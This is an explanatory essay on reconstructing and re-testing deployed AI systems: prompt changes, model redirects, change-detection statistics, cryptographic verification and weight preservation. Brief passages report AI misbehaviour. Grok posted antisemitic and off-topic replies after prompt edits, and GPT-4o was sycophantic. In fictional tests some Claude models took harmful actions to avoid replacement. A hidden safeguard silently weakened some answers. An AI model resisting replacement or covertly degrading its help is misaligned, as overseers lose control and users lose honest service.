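Three times in 2025, a change to Grok's instructions caused a scandal. Grok is available in its own app and on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users' posts. In February, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking for confirmation, and xAI removed it. Because users had captured the wording, anyone with access to the same model could have asked it the same questions with and without the line.

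The second change left less evidence. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not publish the wording, so outsiders had the posts and Grok's replies but could only guess at the instruction.

xAI then started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps the earlier versions of each file. In July, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on X. Readers of the published file noticed a new line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and xAI deleted it. In its apology, however, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had activated outdated instructions for 16 hours. One of them told Grok to reflect the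 tone of the post it was answering. xAI said that the underlying language model was not at fault, and that it had found the harmful lines through experiments.

Because xAI printed those lines, outsiders could run a rough re-test by adding them to a prompt for a Grok model. A proper re-test needs the full prompt the model received and the posts whose tone Grok was supposed to match. A history of the published file can't supply either, since other code may add to the prompt before it reaches the model.

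Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024 and keeps dated earlier versions online. The published texts have left out the instructions for tools such as web search, and they don't apply to the API. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google kept a comparable public history for ChatGPT or the Gemini app. OpenAI announces some changes to ChatGPT's prompt but doesn't publish the exact wording, which an investigator would need. In January 2026, for example, it wrote that an update would make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone.

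### A dated address that led to a newer model

In spring 2025, developers could reach a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the address gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. Many took the date to mean that the model behind it was fixed. In May, Google released a newer preview, 05-06, and redirected the old address to it. Google announced the redirect when it made the change, and 9to5Google carried its statement that the March version "now points to the most recent version", so developers did not need to do anything. The complaint was that Google gave no advance notice.

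A long protest on Google's developer forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, called for dated model names to be permanent. One developer would have preferred the old endpoint to stop working, because an error is obvious at once, while a changed model can take hours of debugging to discover. Others replied that Google had labelled the model a preview and reserved the right to change it. The label was fair warning that the model might disappear, but not that requests to the old endpoint would keep succeeding with a different model.

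One developer posted the data returned by a redirected request to the March address, and its version field named the May model. Developers who had saved complete responses could therefore tell later which model had produced each one. If they had saved only the model name they requested, they would have attributed the May model's failures to the March model.

According to the protest's author, the redirect also kept the team behind Aider, a widely used test of coding models, from correcting a mistake it had found in its published cost figures for the March version, because the team could no longer run the model at that address.

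The March version seems to have remained available elsewhere for a while. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a user reported that the version field at a separate free address, with "exp" in place of "preview", still showed the March model on 7 May. A forum user called H_Express pointed out that Google then paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, another user wrote that the March version was still available through Vertex, Google's cloud service. These are users' reports, and only the first is supported by a version field. If they are right, a re-test was possible for some weeks, but only for someone who knew about these other routes.

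Google replied to the protest after eight days that it would take the feedback into account. According to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, it later redirected the 05-06 address too, this time to the general release. Under its current definitions, Google gives preview users notice before a withdrawal but does not promise that a withdrawn address will return an error instead of another model's answers.

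### Switching models within a conversation

In September 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that tests had begun. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said the system decided message by message, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder reported that users had identified one of the models involved as gpt-5-chat-safety. Users couldn't turn the switching off at the time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

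The forum post *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) quotes OpenAI's later explanation that a note reading "Used GPT-5" sometimes appears under a reply. The switching has continued into late 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, the company still reserves the right to change models automatically for safety, and in workplace and university accounts it may also do so for personal finance features when a user has selected an older model.

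Suppose a distressed user selects GPT-4o, but the fourth of six replies comes from GPT-5. GPT-4o writes the fifth and sixth replies, which build on GPT-5's text. To re-test the sixth reply, an investigator should keep the first five unchanged and run GPT-4o on the user's next message. Re-testing the fourth reply requires GPT-5. To estimate how often the whole conversation would go wrong, the investigator also needs the router, because a different second reply might change the user's next message and therefore which model the router picks. If nobody recorded the switch, the investigator may run the wrong model without knowing it. Conversations about distress are the most likely to trigger a switch and among the most likely to need investigating.

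Anthropic now labels comparable switches. Its Fable models run automated checks on every request and pass some blocked requests to a less capable Opus model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The Claude apps show a notice and label the reply with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Developers using the API have to turn this feature on.

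The checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. A log of only the user's messages might therefore not explain why Opus answered. The checks also change over time. Anthropic updated the biology check in its own products on 6 August 2026, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow, so for a while the same question could have reached different models on different platforms.

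When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, one safeguard could make answers to requests about developing frontier language models less useful without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, but users could not tell whether the safeguard had affected a particular reply. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) records the outcry and the company's decision to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff."

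Flagged requests now go visibly to an Opus model, which helps with new conversations but doesn't show which earlier answers the hidden safeguard had weakened. Resending an old request would probably produce an openly labelled Opus reply, not what the original user got. An investigator trying to explain a poor answer from those first days would need Anthropic's record of whether the safeguard had been active for that request.

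### Reasons for quick and quiet changes

Developers have good reasons to make a change before they explain it. OpenAI's quick revision of GPT-4o's system prompt reduced the harm from the model's sycophancy before the rollback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so waiting even a few hours would have exposed many more users to the problem.

Anthropic gave a different reason for hiding the Fable 5 safeguard. People can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden one could be narrower, so the company could release the model sooner with very few false alarms. Cost and speed are also reasons. OpenAI said it cut thinking time because users preferred faster responses, and shorter thinking also uses less computing power. The Gemini protest speculated that Google wanted developers to test its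 new preview and didn't want to break their software by shutting down the old one.

These arguments support making a change immediately, and in some cases not announcing it, but none of them justifies leaving it unrecorded. A company can fix a prompt urgently and still save the old text, the new text and the time of the change. It can also attach a configuration number to every reply in its logs. An attacker learns nothing from a private record, and the company can publish the details once the danger has passed. Saving a system prompt means storing only a few pages of text. Keeping an old model running is much more expensive, but a company can store the weights without serving them.

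A company's private record of changes is of little use to outsiders unless the company agrees to share it or can be forced to. The record also has to be automatic, because the person making a change may not write it down. The May 2025 change to Grok bypassed xAI's review process, but xAI could still say that it happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which suggests that some system had logged the edit.

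## Checking whether two systems behave the same

Outsiders rarely see a company's record of changes, but they can compare a service's outputs on different dates. An investigator who receives a restored model needs to make the same kind of comparison to check that it behaves like the one that failed. Both comparisons test whether each possible reply is as likely from one system as from the other.

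Let $P$ be the distribution of replies from one system and $Q$ the distribution from the other, or from the same system at a later date. A hypothesis test starts by assuming that they are equal:

$$H_0: P=Q \qquad\qquad H_1: P\neq Q$$

The tester collects replies from both systems and computes a number that measures how much the two sets differ. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least that large if $H_0$ were true, meaning that the systems behave the same. If the p-value falls below a threshold, often 5%, the tester concludes that the systems differ. With a 5% threshold, identical systems cause a false alarm about 5% of the time. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference, which depends on the size of the difference and the number of replies collected.

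### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for services that return only text. Counting identical replies doesn't work, because two long replies from the same model are almost never the same. Their test instead compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If $k(y,y')$ is that count, the statistic is

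$$\mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k]+\mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

The statistic adds the average agreement between replies within each system, then subtracts twice the average agreement between replies from different systems. If two replies from the same system agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, in either system, and two replies from different systems agree at 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical systems it would be close to zero.

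In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of five open models. The alterations included watermarking and *quantization*, which means storing the weights as less precise numbers to save memory and computation. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial *endpoints*, the addresses at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copies at 32-bit and 16-bit precision. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both copies, and 11 of the 31 did. The outputs of one flagged endpoint, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

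The test did worse in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Its power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which is what flagging 5% of pairs at random would achieve. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be quite large when they ran on different serving software. This matters for archives because a restored model will often run on newer software than the original did.

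### Log-probability tracking

On request, some services list the most likely tokens at each position with their *log probabilities*, the natural logarithms of their probabilities. A probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.69, and 1% has −4.61. Chauvin and colleagues, whose formula for token probabilities appears above, use these numbers to detect changes at very low cost.

They send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output. The service returns the log probabilities of between 5 and 20 candidates for that token. Rounding makes these values fluctuate between identical requests, so they repeat the request and average. If a token is missing from one of the lists, they give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. With $m$ different tokens across all the lists, and averages $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ for token $i$ in the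 earlier and later samples, the statistic is

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

In an invented case with two tokens, the first averages −0.50 before and −0.62 after, and the second averages −1.20 before and −1.00 after. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.20, so $S$ is 0.16.

A *permutation test* checks whether 0.16 is more than noise. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary. The tester pools the responses, say ten from each date, shuffles them into two new groups of ten and computes $S$ again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an $S$ at least as large as the original. The test doesn't assume that the noise follows a particular distribution.

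To compare methods, the team made 290 altered versions of five open models. They trained some on 1 to 512 extra conversations, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the remaining models. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher difference score than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

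| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for sampling each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is more than a thousand times cheaper. Tracking was also far more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected when about one weight in a thousand had been deleted, whereas model equality testing needed half the weights to be deleted.

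The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned. The test doesn't show whether a change came from a new model or new serving software. It could also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. A company could recognise the one-letter prompt and keep answering it from the old model, although getting caught would be embarrassing.

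### Changes detected in live services

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the prompt hourly to 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They had no way of knowing when real changes happened, so they used strict criteria. They counted a change only if $S$, computed between consecutive 24-hour periods, exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

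| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years of tracking, all endpoints combined | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
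| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability because the weights are public. The team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. One change, at a Chutes endpoint, was probably a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

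The count of zero changes for OpenAI is informative, unlike the zeros for Hyperbolic and DeepSeek. With no changes detected in 6.9 years of tracking, the rule of three puts OpenAI's rate below about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year with 95% confidence, assuming changes affect endpoints independently. This upper bound is half the average rate across all providers. It applies only to changes large enough to pass the high threshold, and only to OpenAI's developer endpoints. The study did not include ChatGPT, where OpenAI made the changes described above.

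### Detecting changes from text alone

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for log probabilities. Their method uses *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied. If the scores of the two tokens differ by $g$, and no other token is close, the leader's probability at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

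With a perfect tie, the split is 50–50 at any temperature. If a small update opens a gap of 0.01, the leader's share at a temperature of 1 rises to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces the same one.

Border inputs are easy to find. The team sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. (Answers can vary even at temperature 0, which in theory allows only one, because rounding breaks the tie differently from one request to the next.) They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, then collect only three per prompt at each later check. On an enlarged version of the earlier benchmark, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The next-best method that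 used only text scored 0.61 at that price.

The team found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study, though the two studies used different endpoints and criteria. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one.

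### Testing a restored copy

The same tests can compare a restored model with the original, provided someone sampled the original while it was running. A developer can do this on the day it stores a snapshot by sending a fixed set of prompts to the live service and saving the replies and log probabilities. Years later, an investigator can send the same prompts to the restored copy and run the permutation test.

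Outsiders can also save a model's outputs for later comparison. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets for *You've Changed*, and compared features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. OpenAI had withdrawn four of the models by January 2024, but anyone with the saved texts could still test a restored copy against them. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) describes a similar test that compares which tools two systems choose in the same situations.

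Interpreting the result takes more care than in monitoring, because the investigator needs evidence that the two systems behave the same rather than evidence of a difference. A high p-value is weak evidence of sameness if the test had little power. To check this, the investigator can alter the restored copy slightly, for example with a single step of extra training, and see whether the test detects the change. If it does, and the unaltered copy passes, there is good reason to think that any remaining difference on those prompts is smaller than the deliberate one. A failed test is also ambiguous, because new chips or serving software can cause a difference even when the weights are exactly right, which the investigator can confirm from file records.

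### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. If a developer published the hash of its weights at release, anyone who later receives the archived file can recompute the hash and confirm that the file is identical to the one the developer hashed. A match doesn't show that the developer's servers ever ran that file.

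The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, lists the hash of every file in a release, including weights and configuration files, and adds one *digital signature* covering the whole list. The signature proves that the holder of a particular key vouched for those files and that nobody has altered them since.

Companies often serve a quantized copy of a model, which is harder to verify because its hash is unrelated to the hash of the original weights. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a signature on the copy shows who published it but not that it came from the signed original. Checking that requires repeating the conversion with the same inputs and comparing hashes. An archive should therefore hold the weights in the form the servers used, or else the conversion software and its exact settings. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) calls hashes of the weights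 "necessary and not sufficient", because a verifier also has to authenticate the configuration and the rules for choosing tokens.

Signed records can also cover individual replies. *AEX* (2026) proposes having the service sign a statement that ties each request to its output. This would help settle a dispute over whether a transcript is genuine, but it doesn't prove which weights produced the reply or that no hidden prompt was involved. A draft by Sharif for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, goes further by proposing to sign each output with a key tied to a specific copy of the model. Anthropic already signs the reasoning blocks its API returns, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that only Anthropic can use those signatures to check where the output came from.

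*Hardware attestation* comes closest to proving what a server was running. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine, computes a hash of the software loaded at launch, and signs a report containing that hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the report also includes a fresh number chosen by the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. Nvidia's recent chips extend the protection to groups of GPUs working together, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

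If the hash covers the weights and the serving software, the report shows that a genuine machine started with exactly those files, though the verifier still has to trust the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that these systems protect against hostile software but not against someone with physical access to the machine, such as a company running its own servers. The report also doesn't show whether a particular user's request reached that machine, unless the log links the two.

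Nobody can create such a report after the event, and outsiders can't create one without the company. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own. Attestation can still make the re-test more trustworthy. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running safety tests inside protected hardware, which would also catch an honest mistake such as loading the wrong version of the model.

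### Checking logged replies against stored weights

If an investigator has both the weights and the log, the logged reply is evidence of what produced it. The strictest check is to recompute the reply and compare every bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that this is possible without knowing everything else the server was processing at the time. In tests with unmodified serving software, the calculation depended on the number of requests in the batch but never on the content of other users' requests. The server therefore has to log only that number for each step, plus the lengths of the requests if it processes new prompts and ongoing replies together. The investigator also needs the exact weights in their deployed format and must know the type of chip, the software versions, and how the server divided the model among its chips.

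Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU on ordinary processors, and its results matched theirs bit for bit on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Investigators might therefore be able to reproduce a reply when the original chips are no longer available. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which most leading systems use. A few kernels also add numbers in an unpredictable order, and keeping records cannot make their results repeatable.

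In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) accept small numerical differences instead. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and picking the highest total. With the logged seed, a verifier can generate the same noise, run the logged reply through a trusted copy of the model, and check whether each logged token has the highest total again. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens did. When a token doesn't, the verifier scores it by how far its total falls below the highest. Rounding produces a few small gaps, while the wrong weights or settings produce more and larger ones.

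About 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. Subtler differences, such as lower precision in the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, more than most chatbot replies contain. For one model served on mixed hardware, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. If a company doesn't log the seed, this check works only for replies generated at temperature 0.

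Both methods require access to the weights, which developers of closed models won't give to outsiders. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that doesn't require this access. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, similar to a hash, and the server records commitments to the scores behind its replies. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, and the developer must then prove, without revealing the weights, that the scores behind the replies were close to those of the committed model. If the developer cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches only 1% of the altered replies, the auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of detecting the cheating. The method is better suited to detecting widespread substitution than to investigating one bad reply, because a random sample could easily miss a rare fault.

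### Comparing candidates by likelihood

Suppose the log has no seed and no model version, but the developer has kept two snapshots from around the right date. The investigator can ask which of them was more likely to write the logged reply. Each snapshot reads the logged context and then the reply, and assigns a probability to every token given the text before it. The sum of the log probabilities is the log probability of the whole reply, and the difference between the sums compares the candidates:

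$$\log\frac{P_A(y\mid c)}{P_B(y\mid c)}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log P_A(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})-\log P_B(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the reply, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token, and $c$ is the context. A gap too small to notice at any single token becomes very large over a page of text. In an invented example, a 500-token reply has an average log-probability per token of −0.30 under candidate A and −0.35 under candidate B. The total difference is 500 × 0.05 = 25, so candidate A was $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times as likely as candidate B to produce that exact reply.

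Both candidates could still be wrong, because the ratio compares A only with B. This could easily happen if the service ran a version that nobody stored. A third snapshot that averaged −0.25 would score higher than A by the same factor of 70 billion. The ratio also depends on the configuration. If the investigator uses the wrong system prompt or temperature, the right snapshot can score lower than a wrong one that happens to suit those settings.

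The investigator can also check whether the logged reply's score under A is typical of replies A writes. To do this, the investigator has A write several hundred replies in the same context and scores each one. Suppose they average −0.20 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between replies. The logged reply, at −0.30, is five standard deviations below that average, so A, configured this way, almost certainly didn't write it, even though the reply scored much higher under A than under B.

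Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average score matched that of the correct model, and a detector based on the average then did little better than chance. In an investigation, a different snapshot at a different temperature could produce such a match by coincidence.

### What a stand-in can support

If neither the original nor a good copy survives, an investigator may fall back on a stand-in. The two failure rates can differ by at most the gap $\delta$ introduced earlier, which is usually called the *total variation distance*. If $P_c$ and $Q_c$ are the distributions of complete replies from the original and the stand-in in context $c$, and $F$ is any set of replies, then

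$$\mathrm{TV}(P_c,Q_c)=\max_{F}\,\lvert P_c(F)-Q_c(F)\rvert=\frac12\sum_y\lvert P_c(y)-Q_c(y)\rvert$$

If the distance between a stand-in and the original is 0.02, their failure rates differ by at most two percentage points. The original's rate is therefore between 28% and 32% if the stand-in fails in 30% of runs, but anywhere from zero to 2.1% if the stand-in fails in 0.1% of runs. The distance alone can't narrow this range, because it could come entirely from harmless differences in wording or entirely from extra failures.

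Measuring the distance is also hard. Comparing samples of whole replies doesn't work, since even two identical systems might never produce the same long reply twice. An investigator who has both sets of weights can compare the probabilities token by token. If the next-token distributions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the distance over a reply of at most $L$ tokens is at most $L\varepsilon$. A gap of 0.0001 per token over 200 tokens gives the 0.02 in the example. A developer could use this calculation to decide whether a compressed copy is close enough to archive in place of the full weights.

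None of the monitoring tests measures this distance. Log-probability tracking measures one token after the letter "x", and two systems can match on that token yet answer a message about an eating disorder very differently. Model equality testing averages over its chosen prompts, and its statistic can be zero for distributions that differ. The border-input method computes a total variation distance, but only for single tokens on prompts chosen to exaggerate small changes. Zhou and colleagues' standard for a faithful service is suitably strict, because it requires the distance to stay below a limit for every input in the service's workload. To show that a stand-in meets such a standard in the context that failed, an investigator would need many of the original's replies in that context, and could then count the failures among them directly.

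## Retired models and stored weights

What the developer did after withdrawing a model often determines whether an investigator can test the original system or must use a substitute. *Deprecation* is notice that the developer will withdraw a model on a given date, and the model keeps working until then. *Retirement* is the end of public access. After that, the developer may *archive* the model by keeping a snapshot of its weights, or *delete* it by destroying every copy. Users notice a retirement because their requests fail or reach another model, but they can't see whether the developer kept the weights.

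Developers' definitions of retirement don't establish whether they keep the weights. At OpenAI, a model in the "shutdown" state no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Google Cloud describes its retired models as "permanently deactivated", but a company can permanently deactivate a model and still keep its weights. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, so it presumably keeps the weights of at least some retired models for a while.

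### How much notice developers give

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It may give as little as two weeks for previews. Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. In practice, notice has ranged from six months to none.

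| Model | Notice | End of access | Days | What a request gets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 | An error, unless Anthropic has granted access |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 | A reply from a newer model |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 0 | A reply from Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| GPT-4o in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | An error |
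| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 | A reply from Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | An error |

Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after releasing it, and a single changelog entry announced both the deprecation and the redirection of requests to a newer model. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's notices, Google will also withdraw Gemini 4 Argon and redirect its requests on 15 December 2026, two months after its release. Google's *Gemini deprecations* had defined a shut-down model as "completely turned off". That is true of these models, but requests using their names still work and go to a newer model, as happened with the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview in 2025.

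The notice period is an outsider's last chance to run a few hundred tests without the company's help, and people who haven't used the model before may have even less time. Google Cloud blocks new access to a stable model a month before retirement. On 18 September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models in its API to people who had already used them. It stressed that the models were not deprecated, but deprecated two of the three text models 45 days later. An investigator who took up a Gemini 2.5 Pro case in October, with no record of using the model, could not have tested it through Google's API.

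xAI also redirects old names. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, the company retired eight models that day, and requests to most of them now go to Grok 4.3 with little or no reasoning. One of the eight was grok-4-0709, although xAI's 2025 documentation had promised that the model behind a dated name would not change. The original was still available elsewhere for a time. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* gives 15 August as the retirement date on Oracle's cloud, three months later. Anthropic's partners also set their own dates on the platforms they run, so an investigator should check other clouds before giving up on a retired model.

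### The long withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is leaving service in stages over 17 months. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. Business and university customers could still use it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with instructions written by users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that custom GPTs then moved automatically to newer models. A custom GPT that gave someone dangerous advice in 2025 may therefore still exist with the same name and instructions but different weights.

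Developers lost access to the chat version of GPT-4o in mid-February 2026, after what VentureBeat described as a transition period of roughly three months. In January 2027, OpenAI will retire the two dated snapshots it still lists. They are from August and November 2024, so anyone who sends them the hunger message is testing a substitute for the sycophantic model of April 2025. OpenAI gave three months' notice for these snapshots, half of what its current policy promises for generally available models, and doesn't explain the difference on its deprecation page.

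Retirement can also end access to other companies' products. Many developers have *fine-tuned* an OpenAI model, meaning they trained it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down these versions along with the original model. A clinic that fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer patients' questions will be unable to re-test its chatbot after 14 January unless OpenAI helps. The clinic might also lose track of its system prompt. OpenAI used to let developers store prompts on its servers, but it scheduled that feature to end on 30 November 2026 and told developers to move the text into their own code.

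### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic also promised to write a report on each model it deprecates, including an interview with the model, and to store it with the weights.

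Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving the weights of retired models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The last and most speculative reason is model welfare, the possibility that models have interests that retirement could harm. The list does not include investigating failures, though research on past models is closely related.

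In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström objects to the first reason, arguing that if developers have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI into dangerous behaviour, they should not have deployed that AI. The case for keeping evidence doesn't depend on this reason or on welfare. Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, dismissed two of the four reasons as "bizarre science fiction" but fully supported archiving weights.

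Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, from February 2026, went beyond the original promise by offering continued access. Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it in the Claude app for all paying users. Developers can apply to use it through the API, and Anthropic says it intends to approve requests liberally. An outsider can therefore still run Opus 3 hundreds of times on a saved conversation. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models, and requests to Claude Opus 4, which it retired in June 2026, fail.

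OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI appear to have made no comparable public promise. When Anthropic announced its own, Mowshowitz wrote that the steps went beyond anything seen at other labs. The closest OpenAI has come is a post about one model, GPT-4, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in May 2025. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* quotes his promise to "proudly keep your weights on a special hard drive" to give to historians. On OpenAI's developer forum, Lify, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, has asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after deprecation. The other companies may still keep old weights, which cost little to store and are useful for research, but an investigator has no promise to rely on.

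### The promise as a rule of evidence

Anthropic did not write its commitment for accident investigators, and the commitment does not meet several of their needs. It applies to "models" without saying whether each revision counts as one. The name GPT-4o covered two sets of weights within one week of April 2025. A company that kept only the final version could truthfully say that it had preserved GPT-4o. A rule designed for re-testing would cover every set of weights deployed to users, even one that was live for only a few days or reached only some users.

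The part of the promise about internal use may be important. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Its staff may still use such models widely, and the promise would then cover them. But Anthropic doesn't define "significant" use, so a model that did something alarming in a brief internal trial might not qualify.

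The commitment also names only weights. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* takes this as shorthand for the weights plus the model's design and the code that runs it. This reading is sensible, since the weights are useless without instructions for combining them. Even so, it leaves out system prompts, filters, routing and the exact state of the live servers, which were the parts that mattered in the serving bugs of 2025 and the Claude Code problems of spring 2026.

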